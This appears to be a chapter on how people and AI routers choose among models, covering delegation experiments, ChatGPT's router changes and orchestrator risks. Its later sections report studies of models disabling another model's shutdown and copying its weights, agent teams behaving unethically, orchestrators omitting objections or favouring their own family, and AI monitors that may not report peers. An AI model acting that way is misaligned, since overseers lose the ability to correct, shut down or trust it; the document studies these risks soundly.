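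## Do people choose the right system?

The 30 seconds a person spends choosing a system are worthwhile only if the person chooses better than a simple rule would. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested how well people decide which tasks to do themselves and which to hand to an AI. They ran the first experiment in 2018.

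The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all labelled the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing one of ten labels for each, and earned 5 cents per correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet, an image classifier that gives every label a score estimating the chance that the label is right.

The AI, GoogLeNet, sorted the photos alone, and so did 149 people. Another 154 people could press a button to delegate a photo to the AI. They knew its overall accuracy but didn't see its answer, and they still earned the 5 cents if it was correct. In the reverse arrangement, the AI sorted a photo if its highest score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of the people working alone, and otherwise delegated it to a person. The researchers calculated the results of this arrangement afterwards by combining the AI's answers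 with those of 146 people who had sorted every photo.

| Who sorted the photos | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect selector | 89.9% |

Being able to delegate to the AI raised people's scores by about two points, which could be due to chance. They would have scored higher by delegating all 100 tasks. When the AI delegated to people, its score rose by ten points, even though those people were less accurate than it was. Only three of the 146 pairs in this arrangement did worse than the AI alone.

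The AI closed 78% of the gap between its own score and the perfect selector's, while the people who delegated fell below the AI's own score by 23% of that gap. The language-model routers described earlier closed only 13% to 23% of the corresponding gap, but they had to choose before any model had tried the task. The AI, GoogLeNet, had already tried to label each photo, so the arrangement was in effect a cascade with a person as the second step. GoogLeNet also estimated its own reliability well. Based on its confidence scores, it would be expected to get about 77 photos right, and it did.

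### Why people delegated badly

The comparison favoured the AI in one respect, because the researchers had given it a sensible rule and left people to invent their own. In a second experiment, they tested a similar rule on 453 new participants. Everyone rated their certainty about each photo from 1 to 4. One group received no advice, another was told to delegate any photo rated below 4, and for a third, the software delegated those photos automatically.

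The rule raised delegation far more than it raised scores. Without advice, people delegated 13% of photos and scored 74.8%. With advice, they delegated 34% and scored 76.7%, and with automatic delegation they scored 77.5%. Neither of the last two scores differs significantly from the 77% the AI scored alone.

Fügener and colleagues concluded that people didn't dislike using the algorithm. Participants who received advice largely followed it, and those who received none still delegated more of the photos they felt unsure about. The problem was their sense of certainty. It fell as photos became harder among the 59 easier ones, which at least 70% of people could label correctly, but it had almost nothing to do with difficulty among the other 41. Someone could therefore feel sure of a dog's breed and be wrong, then delegate a photo they would have got right.

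People had too little of what the researchers call metaknowledge, which means knowing what one can and cannot do well, and so when to hand a task over. They did have some, since in the group without advice, the answers people kept were right 43% of the time when they were least certain and 87% when they were most certain. But their judgement was worst on the hard photos, where good delegation could have helped most.

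Part of the problem may be that people and the AI found some of the same photos hard, which would make delegating those photos less helpful. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 0.23 × 0.283 = 6.5% of photos, but the perfect selector's score implies that both were wrong on about 10%.

Feedback made little difference to how people delegated in a 2021 experiment with 289 participants. One group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every photo. They delegated 12.4% of photos to the AI and scored 54.4%, almost the same as the group without feedback. Both groups did far worse than the earlier participants, which the researchers link to a general fall in performance on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic.

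This result also casts some doubt on the claim that reluctance to delegate played no part. Delegating every photo would have raised the average score by more than 20 points, and people who received feedback could see how often the AI was right. Yet the median participant delegated only one photo in 100. Participants may have wanted to do the work themselves or may not have been paying much attention.

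The AI kept its advantage as a delegator in a harder test. When the researchers reduced the photos' resolution, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people working alone scored 48%. The AI could still gain nine percentage points by delegating the photos it was least sure of, although the researchers found the best confidence cut-off by trying many on the same results.

### Information that helps people delegate

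Professionals might know their own limits better than people labelling photographs, a task that needs no training. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this with 149 German real estate agents. Each predicted the listing prices of four apartments, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. For each apartment, the agents first decided whether to use their own prediction or an AI's, without seeing the AI's.

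*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports that agents who received no explanation of the AI expected to be right 54% of the time but were right only 11% of the time, an overconfidence of 43.3 percentage points. Showing other agents charts of how the AI's predictions depended on features such as living space and year of construction reduced this to 29.3 points. Most of the change came from lower expectations, and the small rise in accuracy could be chance.

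In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Across both experiments, explanations led people to delegate more often and more effectively, mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own. For example, a loan officer who sees that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client might start to doubt her own judgement of new clients.

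Lower confidence was useful here because the agents were wrong about nine times in ten. The same explanation could do harm if it made a chemist doubt a correct reading of a spectrum. According to the paper, explanations can mislead people if the AI has learned a false pattern.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked at which information people need. They asked 240 people to judge whether various Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. One group could look up how income varied with these features, a second could look up how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people, a third could see both, and a control group saw neither.

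People with both kinds of information scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group. Either kind alone raised scores by less than three points, and those gains could be due to chance. The group with both didn't delegate significantly more cases than the control group, so most of its gain probably came from delegating the right ones.

A list of each model's strengths may not be much help on its own. A chemist who knows that the coding model is good at debugging but poor at statistics still has to recognise whether a failed script contains a coding bug or a statistical mistake.

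### Choosing among AIs

In all these experiments, people chose between themselves and one AI, so the results on metaknowledge don't show how well the chemist would choose between two models. A person looking at a photograph can try to name the animal and notice how sure they feel. The chemist has no such feeling about whether the coding model can fix a script, and has to rely on its record or on a few remembered successes. But people's overconfidence in their own ability matters less when they can't do the work themselves.

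Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, came somewhat closer by giving people two helpers, another person and a Llama language model. Participants answered 60 multiple-choice mathematics questions at elementary, high-school and college level. For each question, they could answer alone or use either helper's answer. Once they had handed a question over, they couldn't change the answer.

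The researchers gave the human helper the same accuracy as people working alone in a pilot study, who got about 80% of elementary questions right, 55% of high-school questions and 44% of college questions. The AI scored 62%, 44% and 51%, so on average it was the better choice only for college questions.

| How people chose | Correct | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No helpers (pilot) | 59.3% | 4.4 points |
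| Free choice | 58.1% | 3.1 points |
| Software suggested a choice | 61.4% | 3.4 points |
| Suggestions, plus forced delegation after an error | 65.2% | 2.9 points |

In the last group, anyone who answered a question wrongly on their own had to hand over the next one at the same level. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that, without guidance, people are poor at deciding when to use the helpers. The evidence is weak because each group had only 20 people. People with free choice scored about one point lower than people with no helpers, which is well within the margin of error. Even the seven-point difference between free choice and forced delegation is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could also be chance.

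The scoring also makes the result hard to interpret. Participants earned 10 points for a correct answer but lost 3 for using the AI and 7 for using the human helper. On a college question, using the AI would earn an average of 0.51 × 10 − 3 = 2.1 points, while guessing at random among four options would earn 2.5. Guessing was therefore the better way to earn points, even though asking the AI would have roughly doubled the chance of a correct answer. Low accuracy in this study doesn't necessarily mean that people chose badly under its scoring rules.

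When people could see a helper's answer and overrule it, they scored 61.6% by choosing freely, about the same as by following suggestions. This is closer to how people use chatbots, since a chemist can read a coding model's answer and try another model if it looks wrong. It also takes longer, because the person has to check the answer.

None of these experiments measures how often a person picks the right model from a set of specialists. In the invented example with three specialists and a generalist, the selector had to be right more than 62.5% of the time to be worth using. Whether the chemist would manage that probably depends on how different the models are and how much the chemist knows about them.

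### ChatGPT before and after the router

OpenAI has moved the choice of model between people and software several times, with hundreds of millions of users. This gives some idea of what people do when they can choose a model but don't have to. However, it wasn't a controlled experiment, and the choice was mostly between faster and more capable general models rather than between specialists.

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. The default, GPT-4o, was fast and cheap. Reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave stronger answers but could take 10 to 15 minutes (TidBITS, *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT*, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the old menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, 2025).

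With GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the menu of models with a router. The name covered fast models, reasoning models and smaller versions of both, and the router selected one for each request. OpenAI said it hoped to eventually combine them into a single model.

Altman said soon after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports these figures in wording that could refer to shares of users or of requests. These shares can differ greatly. If everyone sent ten requests a day and the router gave one of them to a reasoning model, 100% of users would have used reasoning, but for only 10% of their requests.

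Reasoning became at least seven times as common among free users and more than three times as common among Plus subscribers. Most free users had apparently never switched from the default. Some may not have known they could, or may not have wanted to wait. TidBITS expected the router to help these people and frustrate those who had chosen their models carefully.

### The complaints

Many users were frustrated. OpenAI had withdrawn the older models they were used to on the same day it introduced the router. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows new models closely, noted that old conversations would reopen in the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had matched to the previous model. Some users had come to treat a particular model as a friend or therapist, and others complained that the new answers were worse.

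It is hard to tell how much of this was about the router. A user who missed GPT-4o's personality would have been unhappy even if the router had made perfect choices. But the router also had bugs, which OpenAI said it had fixed. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told Goldman that the system might sometimes send parts of one query to different models and combine answers that contradicted each other. He couldn't confirm this, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its router works.

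OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. It also added a menu with three modes, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* describes. Auto left the choice to the router, while Fast and Thinking let users choose a quick answer or a reasoned one. OpenAI first cut the number of reasoning requests subscribers could make, then temporarily raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week. Limits like these also affect how much people use reasoning models, so Altman's figures don't reflect the router's choices alone.

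### Why OpenAI removed it for free users

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and for subscribers to Go, a plan that cost $5 a month in some countries. Their requests now went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model. OpenAI also stopped automatically moving their sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

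OpenAI said it had removed the router "to maximize choice", according to a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The company also said that free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back when the technology improved.

The Decoder gives another explanation, from an unnamed source. According to the source, the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. This is plausible, since people with casual questions may not wait two minutes for a better answer. But the article gives no figure for the decline, and other things could have affected daily use over the same four months.

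Cost is a third possible reason, because reasoning models are more expensive to run and free users pay nothing. A Gizmodo reporter argued that OpenAI was relying on many people not to notice which model they were using, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. All three explanations could be true, because people who dislike waiting and a company that wants to spend less may both prefer the fast model.

### How ChatGPT selects models in late 2026

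OpenAI gradually moved the choice back to paying users as well. In March 2026 it reduced their menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro. It moved automatic switching to an option in a separate settings menu, according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). Switching stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto, so some people kept the router without making a new decision. With GPT-5.5, a later model, Instant could still pass a difficult request to Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains that users might not see this happen if the reasoning was brief.

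Automatic switching ended for Plus and Pro chats on September 14, 2026, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained*, an independent guide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes the same change for company and university workspaces, except those with a special routing system for medical questions.

Since October 2026, a ChatGPT user's plan has largely determined which model answers in ordinary chats, and the user decides how much reasoning it does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Sol as the model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users. Paying users can choose reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High, depending on their plan. A Pro level above these uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users can select Think for harder questions, and OpenAI says this option uses the older GPT-5.6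 Luna.

The person therefore no longer has to compare a long list of models, but still has to judge how hard the question is, which people did badly in the photo experiments. Here they have to judge the difficulty for an AI, for which a long calculation may be easy and a simple-looking question about a diagram hard.

People can choose a system more easily if they look at an answer first. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 was current, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* advised readers to start with the best model available at its lowest reasoning level, and to raise the level if the answer wasn't good enough. This is a cascade in which a person checks the quality of each answer.

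Some selection still happens without the user. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro so that several agents can work on different parts of a task at once, which makes it an orchestrator. The user chooses the Pro level, but the system divides the work among the agents. Users can follow the agents' progress and see what each one did.

OpenAI still sets the defaults. When it added GPT-6.1 Terra to Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and coding, it said some subscribers might see Terra at medium reasoning where a preset had previously offered GPT-6.1 Sol at light reasoning. Someone who always uses the preset would get a different model without choosing it.

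### Judging the router

Altman's figures show that the router changed what people used, but not whether it chose well. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests need a reasoning model. A good router might send seven of those ten to a reasoning model, while another might send seven requests picked at random. Usage would be 7% in both cases, but on average fewer than one of the random picks would need a reasoning model, and the rest would make people wait unnecessarily.

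A better test would give the same sample of requests to both models and compare the answers, waiting times and costs. It would also need to count the requests that the router should have sent to the reasoning model but didn't. Daily usage figures can't replace such a test, because people may leave after a slow, correct answer or stay after a quick, wrong one.

The low use of reasoning models before August 2025 doesn't prove that people chose badly, because GPT-4o may have been good enough for most of what they asked. But a rate below 1% among free users suggests that few of them were comparing models for each request. In practice, OpenAI chose for them by setting the default, and it did so again in December.

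The operator's costs complicate this further. When the router launched, some users suspected that it was saving OpenAI money by sending difficult requests to cheaper models. Altman's figures suggest the opposite on average, since the use of reasoning models went up. Both could be true, because a router might send more of the public's requests to expensive models while assigning cheaper models to people who used to pick o3 every time.

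Removing the router probably saved money too. A company can cut its costs with a router that favours cheap models or with a cheap default that few people change. In July 2026, OpenAI charged developers $5 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Axios. These are prices rather than OpenAI's own costs, but they suggest that a company's costs can depend heavily on which model people get when they don't choose one.

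A laboratory that runs its own router can set λ, the weight on cost in the routing formula, to suit its work. A ChatGPT user can raise the reasoning level for an important question, but OpenAI chooses the default for everyone who leaves the setting alone.

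## Does an AI that selects other AIs create a new alignment problem?

When ChatGPT's router chose badly, the user got a slow or weak answer. An orchestrator in a laboratory could do more damage, because it would also tell the other models what to do. Suppose the chemistry model can work out which reagents a synthesis needs but has no access to mail, while the correspondence model can send orders but has little training in chemistry. An orchestrator that instructs both could obtain a dangerous substance that nobody had asked for, which neither model could easily do alone.

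### The overseer argument

Ngo made this point about Drexler's narrow services in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He imagined an "overseer service" that developers train to combine the other services for whatever task comes up. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Combining systems well on new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world.
2. For most complex tasks, some combination of the available systems performs well, and the overseer can call on any of them.
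3. If the overseer has goals of its own, it can use the systems' combined abilities to pursue them.
4. Keeping each system narrow then does little to limit what the whole arrangement can do.

Carlsmith's warning that well-coordinated specialised systems may act like a single general agent leads to the same conclusion.

Ngo's claim about broad understanding fits routers poorly, since nearest-neighbour routing works well without such understanding. But Ngo was writing about new tasks, which may have no similar past requests to look up, and about combining systems as well as picking one.

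There is some evidence that a selector could command abilities far beyond its own. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of eleven models act in turn as orchestrator, working on a task itself but free to pass parts of it to the others. On GAIA, a test of general tasks that need tools such as web search, the models succeeded 40.7% of the time on average. *DecisionBench* estimates that the average could have reached 67.5% if each orchestrator had handed every task to the model with the best record on the main skill involved. For MiniMax-M2.5, one of the weaker orchestrators, the estimated rise was from 17% to 80%. These estimates are optimistic upper limits, and in practice, giving orchestrators better information about the other models barely changed their average success.

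In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply similar reasoning to networks of agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrator assigns the work and writes the report. Together, they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

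They suggest that a collection of agents could suddenly become a patchwork AGI. The agents might stay the same while somebody introduced an orchestrator that was better at assigning tasks. A laboratory that had tested each model separately would have no reason to repeat those tests. The researchers also think a patchwork AGI could arise without a central orchestrator, if agents found each other and traded skills directly. Overseeing the selector would offer less protection in that case, because no single system would select the agents. This is a hypothesis about future networks, and it doesn't depend on any agent having harmful goals.

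Ngo's argument depends on the selector having goals, and its training may determine whether it acquires any. Developers score a system over a stretch of activity called an episode. If each episode is a single request, training doesn't reward a router for affecting later requests. Ngo thought an overseer would probably need episodes of any length, because it would have to carry out and monitor complex plans. An orchestrator that developers score on a three-month project could do better by getting a larger budget or wider access in the first week, even if nobody meant it to seek either.

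### Shah's reply

Shah answered that a system can have broad understanding and still provide a bounded service, such as translation. He also argued that an overseer could consist of bounded services. In the laboratory, one service might split a request into parts, another might match each part to a model, and a third might merge the answers, without any of them needing to follow a project for three months.

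Shah agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous. People could still monitor which services the overseer called for which tasks, and limit the information each service received. If the correspondence model received a request during a task that involved only debugging code, that would be a reason to look more closely. But Shah acknowledged that the danger of a system working against its monitors would remain.

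Even a time limit may not fully contain a system. Ngo asked whether a bounded service would seize extra resources if they helped it do its job. Shah said it would, but that hopefully it couldn't find and use very many before its time ran out. This is more reassuring for a router that runs for half a second than for an orchestrator that runs for a week.

Ngo had expected the reply about bounded services, and he thought the real disagreement was whether an overseer built that way could compete. Shah agreed that the crux was whether tasks can be decomposed. Ngo allowed that a powerful AI might have separate parts, but he doubted that people could specify or even understand them without losing too much performance. Systems that learned their own internal structure were already beating hand-designed ones. If having separate parts were enough, he wrote, each lobe of the human brain could count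 as a service.

Today's orchestrators give some support to both sides. They often pass work to other models in plain language, so people can understand at least some useful decomposition. But the orchestrator itself is usually a large general model that learned its own internal structure, and nobody has divided it into bounded services.

A selector can make a group of AI systems less safe even if it has no goals of its own. It can learn from the wrong measure, combine harmless pieces of work into a harmful result, control what people see, or favour some models over others.

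### Learning from the wrong measure

Suppose two chemistry models each interpret 80% of spectra correctly. In the other 20% of cases, one gives a confident wrong answer and the other reports uncertainty instead of answering. A chemist who can't check the answers straight away marks 95% of confident answers as helpful and never marks a report of uncertainty as helpful. The overconfident model gets a 95% approval rate and the honest one gets 76%. A router trained on these ratings will send every spectrum to the overconfident model, although the honest one is safer to rely on.

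An AI that selects other AIs poses an ordinary alignment problem, like the maze-solving AI that learned to look for green arrows. But a fault in the selector changes which model people rely on, even if nobody has changed the models themselves.

Measuring the final result can also miss bad selection. Each time an orchestrator handed over part of a task, Gao and colleagues checked whether it had picked the model with the best record on the skill involved. Random picks would be right about 10% of the time. Orchestrators given only the models' names were right 14.2% of the time, and those that could look up past success rates while they worked were right 29.5% of the time. When descriptions based on developers' claims and public leaderboards were added to the instructions, the rate was only 7.5%. Yet average performance on the tasks was statistically indistinguishable across these conditions.

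One likely reason is that the orchestrators did most of the work themselves. Even on GAIA, where they delegated most often, orchestrators given only a list of names delegated just 0.41 times per task, so better choices couldn't change many results. But training an orchestrator only on final scores in this setting would put little pressure on it to choose well, and developers might not notice if its choices got worse.

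Outsiders can cause bad choices too, because crafted inputs can mislead routers, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RerouteGuard*.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Suppose a bank asks a team of AI agents to increase its profit on loans. One agent finds the areas where customers accept the highest rates, another writes offers for those areas, and a third forecasts the revenue. Each can do its part competently while the combined plan leads the bank to charge some ethnic groups more for the same loan.

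*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar task, modelled on the case of Countrywide Financial, an American lender that faced a $355 million settlement over discriminatory lending. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks that set a business goal against ethical behaviour. In ten of the tasks, the team acted as a consultancy whose members emailed each other. In the other two, a manager split up a software project and assigned the parts to coding agents.

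In the main experiments, every agent was the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with a different role. The teams achieved more for the business than single agents but behaved less ethically. The researchers defined ethical behaviour mainly by the constitution, the document of principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. On a seven-point scale, single agents' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than the teams'. Single agents also refused more tasks, which raised their scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded.

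An AI did this grading, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing whether each came from a single agent or a team. People gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and the teams 0.38.

Based on the transcripts, splitting up the work seemed to be part of the cause. Consultancy agents that could see the whole project raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, often didn't. In one of the software tasks, agents built a system to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, and the researchers had made false articles more popular on average. Single agents combined a language model with explicit safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams mostly relied on a language model without safeguards.

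The problem didn't require any agent in these teams to have a hidden goal. The researchers also tried 90 different consultancy teams, with between three and 16 agents and various chains of command, and found that the structure made little difference. The problem can therefore arise without a central selector, but an orchestrator that splits tasks into narrow parts can easily create it.

The effect varied between models. When the researchers replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the consultancy's ethics gap fell from 48 points to under 5 on a 100-point scale. Its business advantage over a single agent also fell, from 55 points to 6, which left much less reason to use a team. A 15-point gap in a hospital task almost disappeared, but the 14-point gap in the news task stayed the same. The researchers found no general gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly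 on ethics even alone and GPT-5 mini struggled to follow the team's procedures.

Training each model to behave well therefore reduced the problem in some tasks but didn't reliably remove it. The models were copies of a general model playing specialised roles. Separately trained specialists might do worse, because a model with little knowledge outside its field is less likely to recognise that its work is part of something harmful.

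### What reaches the person

An orchestrator that selects models also controls much of the information a person uses to judge its work. Suppose a chemist asks why simulated and measured yields disagree. The chemistry model may identify contamination as a possible cause, while the coding model finds a rounding error. The orchestrator may report only the rounding error, and the chemist then approves a sensible-looking correction without learning about the possible contamination.

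In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, when an agent objected to a proposal or refused to take part, the others often stopped emailing it and carried on. The agent that wrote the final report then saw fewer objections, and the client would see a finished proposal with no sign that part of the team had refused to work on it. The researchers graded the proposals but didn't test clients' reactions, so it is unclear how often the missing objections would have changed a decision.

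The specialised systems depend on the orchestrator for information too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model given part of a task saw only the orchestrator's description of that part and none of the earlier conversation. A model may therefore carry out its part of a task that it would refuse if it saw the whole.

This limits what a person achieves by approving plans. The Claude Code users who rejected 39% of plans could object only to what they saw or already knew. An orchestrator may be able to get approval by leaving out the strongest objection, without lying. If developers train it on approvals, it may learn to do this for the same reason that Drexler's recommender might learn to manipulate people.

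### Favouring certain models

Some selectors choose models for their reputation. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025) describes a test of JARVIS, a system in which a language model selects other models. Given five image-captioning models, the selector picked the same one for every prompt. The descriptions it saw included each model's number of likes on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. When it saw only the models' names, it chose one object-detection model in 99.82% of cases, apparently because of what it had learned about that model in training.

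Some other selectors seem to prefer models from their own company. If a company makes three of eleven models, each of the three would choose one of the other two 20% of the time by chance. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though this figure rests on only 52 handovers. The ratio was about 1.5 to 1.9 for two DeepSeek models and Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's other models less often than expected by chance.

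These ratios can't distinguish favouritism from good judgement, because a company's models may be the best for some tasks. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) has the same limitation. Its researchers asked GPT-5 to solve 300 very hard exam problems as well and as cheaply as possible by calling on two OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and two Qwen models. It called the OpenAI models in 98% of cases. But the small model Qwen3-8B, given the same role, sent 73% of the problems to GPT-5. A preference for its own family can't explain that choice, though GPT-5's reputation might.

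Experiments in which models judge finished work also give mixed results. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models consistently preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, but their preference varied much more when another model had written the alternative.

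If models favour their own answers, they may be responding to a familiar style more than to a name. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the labels on cybersecurity plans so that a judge saw another model's plan under the judge's own name. This changed scores by an average of 0.0 points compared with anonymous grading. Hiding names from a selector may therefore do little to reduce a preference for familiar style.

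A router can amplify a small bias in the judge whose comparisons it uses. Suppose two models are equally good, but a language model that compares their answers picks the model related to it 60% of the time. A nearest-neighbour router looks at 100 of these comparisons and chooses the model with more wins. If the comparisons are independent, the related model will have more wins about 97% of the time, so it will receive nearly every request. RouteLLM's training data included comparisons made by a language model, so simple routers can also pick up biases this way.

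Some selectors must also choose between AI and people. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), eight language models bet on the predictions of either an algorithm or a human expert in six kinds of task. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model was significantly more likely to pick the better predictor when it was the algorithm. For the Claude 3 models, the median ratio of the two likelihoods was 1.74, so a model that chose the better predictor 50% of the time when it was human would choose it 87% of the time when it was an algorithm.

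The result is a reason to be cautious about letting an AI selector decide when to ask a person. A selector with this bias would give too much work to other AIs, including work the person would have done better. Newer models may behave differently, and the larger model in each family generally chose better.

### Protecting other models

A selector that records how well each model performs can also influence which models an organisation keeps. If it inflated a failing model's scores, the organisation might keep using that model for months.

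A team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song tested a situation like this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. In one scenario, a model graded another model's answers, and the other model would be shut down if it scored below a set threshold. Other scenarios gave the grader access to the shutdown settings or to the files containing the other model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The grader had information about its past interactions with the other model but no instruction to protect it.

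Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all eight models tested protected another model in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, sometimes arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

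The scenarios were artificial, and their wording may have influenced the results. Kahn also describes March 2026 research from Google DeepMind on earlier experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown. The resistance almost disappeared when the prompts stopped stressing the importance of achieving the goal. Song said her team's prompts had no such wording. But they did mention the models' shared history, and protection was more common when that history was good.

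A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the general pattern but not the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model.

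The replication also replaced the AI being graded with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the graders protected people and AIs about equally. This makes loyalty among AIs a less likely explanation than a general reluctance to cause serious harm to a colleague. Song's group says in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that "peer-preservation" only describes the behaviour and doesn't imply that the models have real intentions.

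Either explanation is a problem for a laboratory that relies on the scores. But the experiments concern grading and shutdown, and an ordinary router neither grades models nor shuts them down. For example, asking a selector which of two models should fix a script doesn't threaten either model.

### Which selectors have which problems?

A small classifier, a language-model router and a long-running orchestrator are all AI selectors, but they carry different risks. The table roughly compares these risks based on what each selector does.

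| Problem | Small classifier | Language-model router | Long-running orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from the wrong measure | Yes | Yes | Yes, and errors are harder to trace |
| Combines harmless parts into a harmful whole | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes |
| Controls what the person sees | Only by choosing who answers | Also through any reasons it gives | Yes, throughout the task |
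| Favours certain models | Through its training data | Also through its own knowledge of models | Yes, including when it grades their work |
| Pursues goals of its own | Very unlikely | Unlikely in a single short choice | Possible in principle |

A classifier that picks one of four models conveys at most two bits of information per request. At 300 requests a day, that is 600 bits, about as much as 75 characters of plain English text. The classifier can't write instructions, and if it keeps no memory between requests, it can't follow a plan. It can still do harm by repeatedly choosing a bad model, but a developer can run it on thousands of stored requests and count how often that happens.

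A language-model router may have the broad understanding that Ngo described. If it only outputs a model's name and retains nothing between requests, it has little opportunity to use that understanding for anything else. The risk grows if its operator lets it rewrite requests, retain earlier ones or call several models in a row, since it then starts to become an orchestrator.

The long-running orchestrator most closely resembles Ngo's overseer, because it has wide knowledge, writes instructions, reads the results and may work for days. The experiments on orchestrators described here found poor choices, lost objections and possible favouritism, but they didn't find an orchestrator assembling specialised systems to pursue a long-term goal of its own. The peer-preservation results come closest to showing this, because the models acted against their instructions, but they did so when a task directly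 confronted them with another model's shutdown.

A small classifier poses the familiar alignment problem of choosing a good measure. An orchestrator brings back much of the problem that specialisation was meant to avoid, because the laboratory again has one general system with access to many abilities. It also adds the risk that models that behave well individually will cause harm in combination, which tests of the orchestrator alone wouldn't reveal.

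### Who checks the selector?

If the laboratory uses a second AI to check its orchestrator, the laboratory has to decide whether to trust the second AI. A third AI could check the second, but the laboratory would then have to decide whether to trust the third.

Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the orchestrator makes a harmful choice in one task out of 100, and a checker catches 90% of those. A harmful choice then gets through in one task out of 1,000. A second checker that also catches 90%, independently of the first, would reduce this to one in 10,000. If both checkers are versions of the same base model and miss the same cases, the rate stays at one in 1,000, and adding more such versions doesn't lower it.

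Experiments give some reason to doubt that AI reviewers will work well by default. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers in the software teams often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the proposal. Simple review steps didn't close the ethics gap between teams and single agents.

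Berkeley RDI warns that an AI monitor might also hesitate to report another model's failures or recommend shutting it down. It infers this from the peer-preservation experiments, in which the grader had information about its history with the other model. A checker that saw only one anonymous log entry would have less reason to protect the model that produced it.

The chain of checkers can stop if the last one has a much narrower job than the selector. Deciding which model should interpret an unusual spectrum may take a lot of knowledge, but checking whether the chemistry model has sent any mail takes a few lines of ordinary code. A person can read and test that code, so the laboratory doesn't need another AI to check it. Some answers are also easier to check than to produce, such as a solution to one of SATzilla's formulas.

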